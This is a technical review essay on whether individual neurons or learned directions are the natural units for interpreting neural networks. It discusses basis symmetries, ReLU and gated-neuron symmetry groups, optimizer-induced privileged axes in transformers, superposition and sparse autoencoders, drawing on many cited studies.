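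Szegedy and colleagues began with a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. The top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions were just as coherent. One direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left and another to a round stroke at the top. They repeated the comparison on AlexNet, a larger network that classifies photographs, and again found shared properties for both units and random directions. They concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the semantic information in a network's high layers.

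They also pointed to word vectors, the lists of numbers that some language systems use to represent words. Earlier work had found that directions among these vectors capture relations and analogies between words. Since the vectors are stable only up to a rotation, their individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

The image experiment doesn't fully support its conclusion, partly because the researchers judged interpretability by looking at short rows of top images and deciding whether the images had something in common. They used no numerical score, so they could easily have missed a modest difference between units and random directions.

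A more serious problem is that top images show only the extreme end of a unit's or direction's range. In the earlier example, a picture of a lamp gives (3, 0) and a picture of a wheel gives (0, 2). Along the diagonal "neuron 1 plus neuron 2", scaled to unit length, lamps score about 2.1 and wheels about 1.4. In a large collection with plenty of both, the ten highest-scoring pictures would all show lamps. A researcher would give the diagonal the same label as neuron 1, although it also responds to wheels two-thirds as strongly.

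Similar images also tend to have similar activation vectors in the higher layers of a trained classifier, so the vectors form clusters. In almost any direction, one cluster extends furthest, and most of the top images for that direction come from it. We should therefore expect random directions to have coherent top images even if the neuron axes are special. Coherent top images show that the space is well organized, which supporters of neuron-level explanations can accept.

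*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a real case of this problem. The best head detector among random linear combinations of units had top images that looked highly consistent. But across the whole dataset, the regions where the combination was active matched the labeled regions less well than those images suggested. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis covers a particular subset of inputs and does not explain a layer's behavior on the rest.

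### Interpretability without coordinates

A proposal called coordinate-free interpretability extends the first view to nonlinear changes of coordinates. It describes a network as a chain of activation vectors, with a function that turns each vector into the next. A researcher may re-express any layer through any reversible smooth transformation g, such as one that replaces a vector's coordinates with its length and a set of angles. The function before the layer must then apply g as its last step, and the function after it must undo g as its first. An interpretability method is coordinate-free if it gives the same structure the same meaning after any such change.

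A low-dimensional summary is one structure that survives a change of basis. Suppose one layer of 512 numbers feeds another layer of 512, but the second layer depends on the first only through 22 numbers computed from it. No reversible change of coordinates can alter this. Researchers can look for such summaries by computing the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In this example, the Jacobian's rank (the number of independent directions in which the output can move) is at most 22 at every input.

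Near any single point, only rank survives a change of coordinates. With suitable coordinates for both layers, the Jacobian at that point can become any other matrix of the same size and rank. Across the whole space, topology also survives. For instance, if all the inputs that produce a certain output form a closed loop, they still form one in any other coordinates.

With this much freedom, sparsity provides no information about the network, because a researcher can always find coordinates in which each layer's function is sparse. The proposal is therefore to restrict the allowed changes, since sparsity probably matters for understanding networks. The suggested restriction could come from structure in the data, such as which pixels are next to each other, or from the training process.

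Another suggestion is to reject coordinates that are too sensitive to the exact weights. A slight change in the weights might barely affect the network's behavior but completely change the coordinates that make a layer sparse. An explanation that relied on those coordinates would not be robust.

Critics of the proposal objected that the architecture already restricts the choice of coordinates, because ReLU picks out the neuron axes. The reply was that this argument works only against linear changes of coordinates. If nonlinear changes are also allowed, ReLU can be rewritten in the new coordinates like any other function, and its axes have no special status.

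But nonlinear changes can also destroy linear decodability, the one claim that survived every linear change of basis. Suppose a layer has coordinates a and b, and b alone indicates whether a lamp is present. If we replace b with c = b + a³, the change is reversible, but b is now c − a³, which is not a weighted sum of a and c. Defenders of the first view usually want to keep linear decodability, because the next layer takes weighted sums of the activations. That is a good reason to allow only linear changes, but then the objection about ReLU applies.

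### Stitching two networks together

Another way to test the first view is to compare two networks that have the same architecture and were trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks might learn the same space but place its axes differently. If so, a general linear map should translate one network's activations into the other's, but matching individual neurons should fail.

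*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* reports this test on pairs of small convolutional networks that sort photographs into ten classes with about 91% accuracy. The researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a "stitching" layer, and trained only that layer. It acted on channels, the maps of values that each convolutional filter produces, and treated every position in the image the same way. The researchers measured how far the combined network's accuracy fell below the average accuracy of the two originals.

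When the stitching layer could be any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the layer could only reorder the channels and multiply each one by a positive number, accuracy dropped clearly more, though still by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. The researchers also compared the activations directly, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect match. In an early layer, it was 0.77 after the best rotation and 0.62 after the best reordering and rescaling.

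The affine map's success supports the first view because it shows that the two spaces hold much the same usable information. The gap also shows that the second network's channels are not simply the first network's in a different order. But a strong version of the view, in which training places the axes at random, does not fit the results well. Reordering and rescaling channels could not undo a random rotation of a wide layer, yet matching individual channels preserved most of the accuracy.

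Some of the gap may also come from the method. Finding the best reordering is hard, and the researchers used an approximate search, so a better match might exist. Even a real gap would not make the neurons meaningless. One network might have separate units for a dog's ears and snout, while another has units for the left and right sides of its face. Both sets could be readable and useful without matching one to one.

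### Moving facts between language models

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that different networks can share a space. The researchers tested whether one language model could use another's internal representation of a fact. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a model normally answers "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's hidden state at the word "France", transformed it, and replaced the first model's hidden state at "Germany" with the result. If the first model then answered "Paris", they counted the transfer as a success.

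The transformation used only a rotation and one overall scale, after adjusting for each model's average state:

new state = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the donor model's state, and μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the donor and the recipient. The rotation R aligns the donor's states with the recipient's as closely as possible, and the number s matches their overall spread. When the models have different widths, R maps between spaces of different sizes. Cheng and colleagues calculated R and s directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, then tested the map on facts about other subjects.

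Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the median success rate was 41%. Replacing a single hidden state doesn't always change the answer, even when the new state comes from the same model, so the right comparison is the median of 55% that the researchers got when they used the recipient's own state for "France". Control maps, including random rotations, never exceeded 2.2%.

More flexible maps rarely did better. The table shows the number of pairs, out of 20, in which each alternative differed significantly from the rotation. Ridge regression fits a general linear map with a penalty on large weights, and its rescaled version also corrects the size of the result. The whitened rotation evens out the variance in all directions before rotating.

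| Alternative map | Better than the rotation | No significant difference | Worse than the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Whitened rotation | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Small neural network (MLP) | 1 | 8 | 11 |

If one model's space were a heavily stretched or sheared version of the other's, a general linear map should have clearly outperformed the rotation. The results therefore suggest that the models share distances and angles, at least for these facts. The small number of training facts may also have favored the rotation, because a general linear map is far less constrained and can overfit more easily.

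The rotations can also be chained, and going from model A to model C through model B kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of going directly. When Cheng and colleagues kept only 256 principal components of each model's states (the directions in which the states vary most), the rotations reached a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Much of what the models share about these facts therefore fits into a fairly small part of each space.

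However, these results provide little evidence about MLP neurons. The researchers swapped hidden states in the residual stream, and rotating the stream while adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the value of every MLP neuron unchanged.

Two models could thus need a rotation to translate between their residual streams whether their MLP neurons were identical and perfectly readable or had nothing in common. To learn about the neurons, researchers would have to compare the MLP hidden layers and test whether a rotation works better there than matching individual neurons.

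### Directions may not be reliable units either

Researchers who give up on neurons as units of explanation often use directions instead. Many of them rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. In its usual form, the hypothesis also holds that a longer vector along a concept's direction means the concept is more intense or more certain, and that the sum of two concepts' vectors represents both concepts together.

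Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both claims in common language models. He used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. He trained a single vector that, applied at four different strengths, steers a model toward four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, with only one at each strength. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

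In a linear network, this would be impossible, because doubling the vector would double its effect on every output. Nonlinear layers make it possible. Suppose three ReLU neurons in a later layer have the values ReLU(α − 1), ReLU(α − 2) and ReLU(α − 3), where α is the strength of the steering vector, and an output equals the first value minus twice the second plus the third. This output is 0 until α reaches 1, rises to 1 when α is 2, and is 0 again from 3 onward, so it responds only to a middle range of strengths. Other neurons with different thresholds could produce a different response at higher strengths.

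One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. He found them by gradient descent, which can exploit any quirk in how the later layers respond, and the model might never produce such vectors on ordinary text. Szegedy and colleagues used a similar search to find tiny changes to images that make a network misclassify them. Hewitt replies that there is no clear reason to regard other steering vectors, such as those calculated from the difference between two sets of average activations, as more natural, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. He invites critics to define naturalness precisely, and accepts that some directions may be linear.

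The objection limits what the experiments show about how models represent concepts on ordinary inputs, but the experiments still count against the assumption that a direction has the same effect at every strength. A researcher who finds that a direction makes a model's writing more negative at one strength has to test it at other strengths too. The same is true of neurons, because each neuron is also a direction, and forcing its value far above its usual range could have effects that its label doesn't predict.

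## Second view: the nonlinearity makes neurons the special axes

Two networks can have the same outputs and still work differently. One program might sort a list by swapping neighboring items until none is out of place, and another by sorting each half and merging the two. They always produce the same list, but an explanation of the first would be wrong about the second. Supporters of the second view draw the same distinction between a network and its rotated version. The rotated network still computes every original neuron, then mixes the results, and the next layer undoes the mixing.

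The equation makes this clear. The rotated vector is r = Qσ(W₁x), so a single rotated coordinate is

rᵢ = qᵢ₁σ(w₁·x) + qᵢ₂σ(w₂·x) + … + qᵢₙσ(wₙ·x)

where wⱼ is the j-th row of W₁. A neuron takes one weighted sum of the inputs and one application of σ. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a densely rotated coordinate takes 4,096 of each, followed by another weighted sum.

With ReLU, neurons and rotated coordinates also vary differently with the input. A neuron is zero on one side of a boundary and rises steadily on the other, so its graph has a single crease. The graph of a rotated coordinate generally has a crease for every neuron it mixes. A researcher could therefore tell them apart by looking only at how each varies with the input.

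### Why a rotation cannot pass through ReLU

If the rotation could act before the nonlinearity, it would merge with W₁ and the mixing step would disappear. An example with two neurons shows that it cannot. Let Q be a counterclockwise rotation by 45 degrees, and take two inputs whose weighted sums are (1, −1) and (1, −3).

| Weighted sums | After ReLU | After Q, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (√2, 0) |
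| (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (2√2, 0) |

In the second row, Q turns (1, −3) into (2√2, −√2), which ReLU then turns into (2√2, 0). A matrix that repaired the change afterwards would have to turn (1, 0) into both (√2, 0) and (2√2, 0), which no function, linear or nonlinear, can do.

### The symmetry group of a nonlinearity

Some changes do pass through ReLU. Doubling a neuron's weighted sum doubles its value, for example, and the next layer can compensate by halving a weight. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* gathers all such changes into the symmetry group of a nonlinearity, which it calls the intertwiner group. An invertible matrix A belongs to the group if there is an invertible matrix B such that

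σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

A researcher can then multiply A into the weights before the nonlinearity and B⁻¹ into the weights after it, and the outputs stay the same without any other change to the network.

| Nonlinearity | Matrices A in the group | Matching matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, σ(z) = z | All invertible matrices | A |
| Sigmoid, σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) | Reorderings | A |
| ReLU | Reorderings with positive rescaling | A |
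| LeakyReLU | The same as for ReLU | A |
| Polynomial, σ(z) = zᵈ with d of 2 or more | Reorderings with nonzero rescaling | A with every entry raised to the power d |

LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. If the slope is 1, LeakyReLU is the identity, so every invertible matrix is allowed. The sigmoid rules out rescaling because it levels off at 1, so doubling its input doesn't double its output.

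ReLU rules out mixing because of where its creases lie. ReLU(2z₁ + z₂) has a crease along the line where 2z₁ + z₂ is zero. Any weighted sum of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) has creases only where z₁ or z₂ is zero, so the two can't match. Each row of A can therefore have only one nonzero entry. That entry must be positive, because ReLU(−z) is nonzero only where ReLU(z) is zero.

The same work proves that ReLU's group and the neuron axes determine each other. Each neuron has a ray, the half-line from the origin along which only that neuron is active. The group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that permute these rays. Conversely, if the group maps a finite set of rays to itself, those rays all lie along neuron axes, in the positive or negative direction. The ray through (1, 1), for instance, can't belong to such a set, because multiplying the first neuron by 2, 3, 4 and so on moves it to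 the rays through (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and infinitely many others.

Proponents of the second view reply to the comparison with a surveyor's map that some fields do favor particular axes. A surveyor has no reason to prefer one pair of axes in a featureless field, but if two straight ditches cross it, axes that run along the ditches fit it better than others. ReLU's creases are like the ditches. The identity function has no creases, so every invertible matrix is in the group and no axes stand out.

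### A retraining test

The researchers checked that this algebra matters in a trained network. They trained another small convolutional network like those in their stitching experiment, to about 87% accuracy, then multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix so that the change took effect before ReLU. The matrix was either a random rotation or a member of ReLU's symmetry group that combined a random reordering of the channels with random positive scales. They froze that layer and all earlier ones, retrained the later layers for as long as the original training, and measured the drop in accuracy.

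Over ten repetitions, the loss was much smaller with the allowed matrices than with the rotations. The later layers had equal time to adapt in both conditions. They could fully compensate for an allowed matrix with a simple change of weights, but no such change exists for a random rotation. This result doesn't depend on whether the neurons are readable, because a rotation before ReLU harms the network by replacing the features that the layer learned with random mixtures of them.

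### The freedom of a gated neuron

The gated neurons of current language models have a different symmetry group. The value of a SwiGLU neuron is SiLU(g·x)(u·x), where g holds its gate weights and u its "up" weights. The gate weights can't be rescaled, because doubling g·x from 1 to 2 multiplies SiLU by 2.41, while doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies SiLU by 2.23, so no single factor in the next layer could undo the change.

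The "up" branch is linear, so its weights can be rescaled more freely. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying a neuron's "up" weights by a number c and dividing its output weights by c leaves the block's output unchanged. Any nonzero c works, including −1. In the earlier example, a neuron with a gate of 4 and an "up" value of 3 had a value of about 11.8. Flipping the sign of its "up" weights changes this to about −11.8, and also flipping the sign of its output weights keeps its contribution to the residual stream the same.

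The sign of a gated neuron's value is therefore arbitrary, and so is a label based only on its highest values. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing both ends of the neuron's range and interpreting each end together with what the neuron adds to the layer's output there.

Gated neurons cannot be mixed with each other either. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons: SiLU acts on each gate separately, and the multiplication pairs each gate with its own "up" value. The second reason is enough by itself. Suppose the gates contribute (1, 0) and the "up" values are (0, 1), so both products are zero. Rotating each vector by 45 degrees before multiplying gives (−½, ½), but rotating the original product gives (0, 0).

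### Where rotation is free in a transformer

A transformer has hidden vectors in several places, and the freedom to rotate them depends on the operations around them.

| Place | Changes of basis that fold into the weights |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation, once the normalization scales are out of the way |
| Attention values | Any invertible matrix, chosen separately for each value head |
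| Attention queries and keys | With rotary position embeddings, only a rotation and a scale for each pair of coordinates |
| MLP hidden layer | Only reordering, and rescaling of the kind that the nonlinearity allows |

The matrices around the residual stream can absorb a rotation and its inverse, but normalization limits which other changes of basis they can absorb. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries before each attention layer or MLP. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so applying it before or after this division gives the same result. Other invertible matrices generally change lengths by amounts that differ from one vector to the next, so the order matters and the surrounding matrices can't absorb them.

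RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, which singles out the axes. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) removes this obstacle by multiplying the scales into the weights that read the normalized vector. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries. This step is linear, so *SliceGPT* folds it into the matrices that write to the stream. When the scales are left in place, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) allows only reordering coordinates and reversing their signs.

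**Attention.** An attention head computes a value vector for every token, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The average uses the same weights for every coordinate. In *FPTQuant*, van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) can therefore multiply a head's value weights by any invertible matrix and its output weights by the inverse without changing the head's output. Heads that share value vectors must also share the matrix.

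An attention head computes the weights of its average from dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that an invertible change to the keys cancels if the queries change to match. But many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. A change of basis must then give the same result whether it is applied before or after those rotations. In a head with 128 coordinates, a rotation that meets this condition has 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation.

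### Using the free rotations

*SliceGPT* uses this freedom to make models smaller. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues rotate the residual stream so that its axes are the principal components of the activations, then delete the coordinates that vary least, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. With up to 25% of the parameters removed, LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on a set of test tasks, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%.

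*QuaRot* instead spreads the variation out. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the MLP's neuron values. They also fold one rotation of the stream, and a smaller one for each head's values, into the weights. RoPE prevents them from folding in a full rotation of the queries and keys, so they rotate these as the model runs. The four-bit version of LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of the original's performance on test tasks and used up to 3.89 times less memory while generating text.

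Later methods learn the rotations through training. *SpinQuant* trains them to reduce the error of the quantized model. Bento and Seabra train them while further training the model itself, with a penalty on large activations. With four-bit weights, their method cut the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of Qwen-2.5 0.5B from 25.6 to 16.8 on a short test passage. It also lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B, but didn't improve that model's accuracy on reasoning tasks.

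The MLP rotation is still an extra step in newer methods such as *ConQuR* (2026) and *LIRQuant* (2026). Engineers have a good reason to avoid it, since it added 3% to 5% to the MLP block's running time in Bento and Seabra's version. The extra time remains because the model must compute the neurons before it can compute the rotated coordinates.

### Why the residual stream has special axes anyway

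In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream don't look like random directions, although we should expect them to if any rotation of the stream is equally good. Elhage and colleagues examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier, and found that a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its coordinates. The kurtosis was also far above 3, the value they expected from an arbitrary basis.

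They first suspected LayerNorm, since it treats coordinates separately. But a model with normalization that works the same way in every rotated basis had outliers at least as extreme. Another possible cause was rounding error, which might favor keeping large and small quantities in different coordinates. To test this, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write.

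Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. The first model still had outliers in the coordinates that its layers worked in, after each layer had undone the rotation. In the second model, whose layers shared no coordinates, only slight traces of them remained. A transformer therefore doesn't need special axes in its stream, but something in training creates them when the layers share a basis.

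Of the remaining possible causes, Elhage and colleagues most suspected Adam, the optimizer that adjusted the weights during training. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly that weight affects the loss. Adam also divides each change by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this makes every change about the same size.

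Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (1.4, 2.8), and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1). In the original coordinates, however, that second step is proportional to (1, 0). The direction Adam moves the network therefore depends on the coordinates used to store its weights, while gradient descent would move it in the same direction in both cases.

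### Testing the case against Adam

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested a second optimizer, which Elhage and colleagues had not done. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Adam reached the same loss in about one-sixteenth as many steps, so few people would train a large model with gradient descent.

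In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of Adam's adjustments to individual weights from the effect of the basis in which Adam makes them. They compared Adam with SOAP, an optimizer that makes the same kind of adjustments in a rotated basis, which it updates during training. They measured the kurtosis of the typical sizes of the residual stream's coordinates, which is 1 when all the sizes are equal. In a model with 125 million parameters, replacing Adam with SOAP lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1.

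The architecture mattered too. With Adam, a redesigned block without the usual normalization layers lowered the kurtosis to 12.0, and replacing Adam as well lowered it to 1.2. Making Adam less dependent on the basis also lowered kurtosis. Adam adds a small constant to the number it divides by, and *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) shows that its steps stop depending on the basis when the gradients are far smaller than this constant. When He and colleagues raised the constant in a 7-billion-parameter model, peak kurtosis fell from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

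In larger models, removing Adam wasn't enough. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models using Muon, an optimizer that doesn't favor any particular set of axes, in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*.

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the token embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | 361 |
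| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

One of the architectural changes gave all coordinates a single normalization scale, and the other placed a trainable matrix next to the embeddings, the starting vectors for each token. Neither change was enough alone, so Adam seems to be only one of several sources of the special axes. Changing the optimizer late may not help much either. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam in models tuned on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on two.

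Two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training, depending on the optimizer, as they can to rounding and to the ablation of single units. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only in a rotation of the queries and keys within each head. They stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but Adam separated them on the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as it separated two copies that differed by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine the attention scores differed by 56%.

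### From special axes to meaningful neurons

This doesn't prove that individual neurons represent concepts. The symmetry group depends only on the nonlinearity, so a network with random weights has the same group as a trained one. Its neuron axes are just as special, even though it hasn't been trained. The outliers in the residual stream similarly show that training can make axes special even when the model could work without special axes.

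The nonlinearity gives training a reason to align concepts with neurons. Suppose a lamp changes the weighted sums of two neurons by (2, −2). If both sums would otherwise be zero, ReLU leaves (2, 0), and half of the lamp signal is lost. If the lamp instead raises a single neuron's sum by about 2.8, a change of the same length, the whole signal survives. ReLU can also remove interference from such a neuron by setting it to zero whenever irrelevant parts of the image push its sum below zero. This account fits the finding in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that rotation made units less readable in an image network with a ReLU at the layer's output, but not in two networks without one.

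But a network can also avoid the nonlinearity's effect. Let a measure how strongly an image suggests a lamp and b how strongly it suggests a wheel, and suppose a layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a + b), ReLU(−a − b), ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a)

The first minus the second is always a + b, and the third minus the fourth is always a − b. Half the sum of these differences is a, so the next layer can recover the lamp signal exactly, even though every neuron responds to both lamps and wheels. The same construction works with any other rotation of a and b. It requires twice as many neurons as quantities, and a transformer's MLP has enough because its hidden layer is about four times as wide as the residual stream.

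## Third view: the right units must be searched for

In the last example, four neurons each responded to both lamps and wheels, but the next layer could still recover the lamp signal. A researcher who labeled the neurons one at a time would miss that signal, and would almost certainly miss it by picking a random direction too. Supporters of the third view think many real layers are like this. In their view, the natural units of such a layer are directions that researchers have to find.

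The search depends on how many concepts the layer represents. If there are no more concepts than neurons, a different basis could give each concept its own axis. If there are more, no basis can do this, and researchers need more directions than there are neurons.

### Coordinates that simplify the connections

One proposal is to rotate each layer until its coordinates affect as few coordinates of the next layer as possible. The entries of the Jacobian between the two layers measure these effects. Suppose the next layer has the neurons ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁ − h₂), and both are active. Each depends on both h₁ and h₂, so all four entries of the Jacobian are nonzero. If we use the coordinates s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and d = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, the neurons become ReLU(√2 s) and ReLU(√2 d). Each now depends on only one coordinate, so two of the four entries are zero.

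For an image network, the search can start from the pixels, whose axes already have meaning. It finds the rotation of the first hidden layer that makes the Jacobian from the pixels to that layer sparsest, fixes that rotation, and moves on to the next layer. In an early trial on a small network for handwritten digits, this changed the middle layer drastically but barely improved the first and last.

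But a sparse Jacobian at a single input is weak evidence, because any one Jacobian becomes diagonal under some pair of rotations. For stronger evidence, the same rotations would have to make the Jacobian sparse at many inputs. A stricter test would search the same layer twice, once for axes that simplify how it depends on the layer before and once for axes that simplify how it affects the layer after. If both searches found the same axes, those axes would probably reflect how the network computes.

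### Splitting a neuron's weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, search a neuron's weights instead of its activations. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, by the matrix that turns the language model's final residual stream into a score for each token. The resulting scores show which tokens w is most closely aligned with, and they have high kurtosis if a few tokens stand out from the rest.

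Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that high kurtosis goes with a single clear concept. In two language models, earlier researchers had identified neurons that each strongly promote one concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in the other.

ROTATE then looks for a vector v, called a vocabulary channel, that has high kurtosis but stays close to w. It minimizes

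−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where cos(v, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and λ sets how much kurtosis matters. The method obtains v by reflecting w, and gradient descent adjusts the reflection. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so the "rotation" in the method's name hardly restricts the search. The two terms of the loss do that.

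After finding one channel, ROTATE masks the tokens that stood out in it and searches again, so the next channel must involve different tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds per weight vector, without passing any text through the model. They then tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it.

In one test, a language model wrote a description of each channel, then 40 texts that matched it and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In another test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and asked to pick the description of the relevant channel from five options. For comparison, the researchers used directions from existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are explained below. The table gives the better of two SAE results in each case.

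| Layer | Channels that passed: ROTATE | SAE | Random | Correct descriptions: ROTATE | SAE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed channels from the weights. When they projected a channel out of a neuron's gate weights, the neuron's activation moved toward zero on texts that matched the channel and barely changed on other texts. When they removed a channel from the output weights and had the model put the remaining vector into words, that channel's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different channel made them appear 14% to 24% more often.

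These interventions are good evidence that one neuron can have several separable parts. They don't show that a better basis of the same size exists, because ROTATE treats each neuron separately and produces dozens of channels for each. It also starts from the neurons. In both Gemma layers, more than half the channels failed the first test.

The method also assumes that weights line up with the vocabulary, which may not hold throughout a model. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared neurons' output vectors with the directions for individual tokens in six 12-layer language models. In the first two-thirds of the layers, these output vectors were about as close to a token's direction as random vectors were. ROTATE doesn't need a match with a single token, and it beat its random baseline at every depth tested, but its largest gains were in middle and late layers.

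### Three concepts in a plane

The simplest layer with more concepts than dimensions has two coordinates and three concepts, say lamps, wheels and trees. We can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- lamp: (1, 0)
- wheel: (−½, √3/2)
- tree: (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these is −½. A later neuron can measure a concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that concept's direction and applying ReLU.

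| Concepts present | Activation vector | Dot products (lamp, wheel, tree) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Lamp and wheel | (½, √3/2) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A concept that appears alone is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes the interference. When two concepts appear together, they halve each other's signals, and when all three appear, the signals cancel out. If each concept independently appears in 1% of images, two or more appear in about 1% of the images that contain any of them, so these errors are rare.

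No change of basis, including a rotation, can give each concept its own coordinate. A weighted sum that responded to lamps but not to wheels or trees would need weights at right angles to both the wheel direction and the tree direction. Those two directions span the whole plane, so the only such weights are (0, 0), and a sum with those weights doesn't respond to lamps either.

According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks use this trick on a large scale. In a space with n dimensions, only n directions can all be at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly so. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64. If 40 other concepts are present at the same strength as lamps, their combined interference with the lamp signal is typically about √40/64, or 10% of its size.

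*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments on toy models, which showed that superposition can arise in training when concepts are sparse. Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

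They also tried to prevent superposition, even by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose four equally common contexts are each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but must guess among three words in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model must always guess between two words, but its average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors a neuron that fires in two unrelated contexts.

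### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues instead left the language model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find the directions. An SAE turns each activation vector h into a longer list of numbers f, called the code, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Df + b

The matrices E and D are the encoder and decoder, and b and c are biases. Each column of D is a direction in the layer's space, and each entry of f is the amount of that direction in h. Bricken and colleagues call these directions features. Training minimizes the average over many activation vectors of

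‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared length on the left measures the reconstruction error. The sum on the right, an L1 penalty weighted by λ, keeps the SAE's total activity low. The columns of D have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and enlarging the columns.

In the 120-degree example, an SAE with three units can represent a wheel with the code (0, 1, 0), whose sum is 1. If its units instead pointed in both directions along the layer's two axes, the code would need 0.5 of one unit and 0.87 of another, for a sum of 1.37. The penalty therefore favors the three concept directions.

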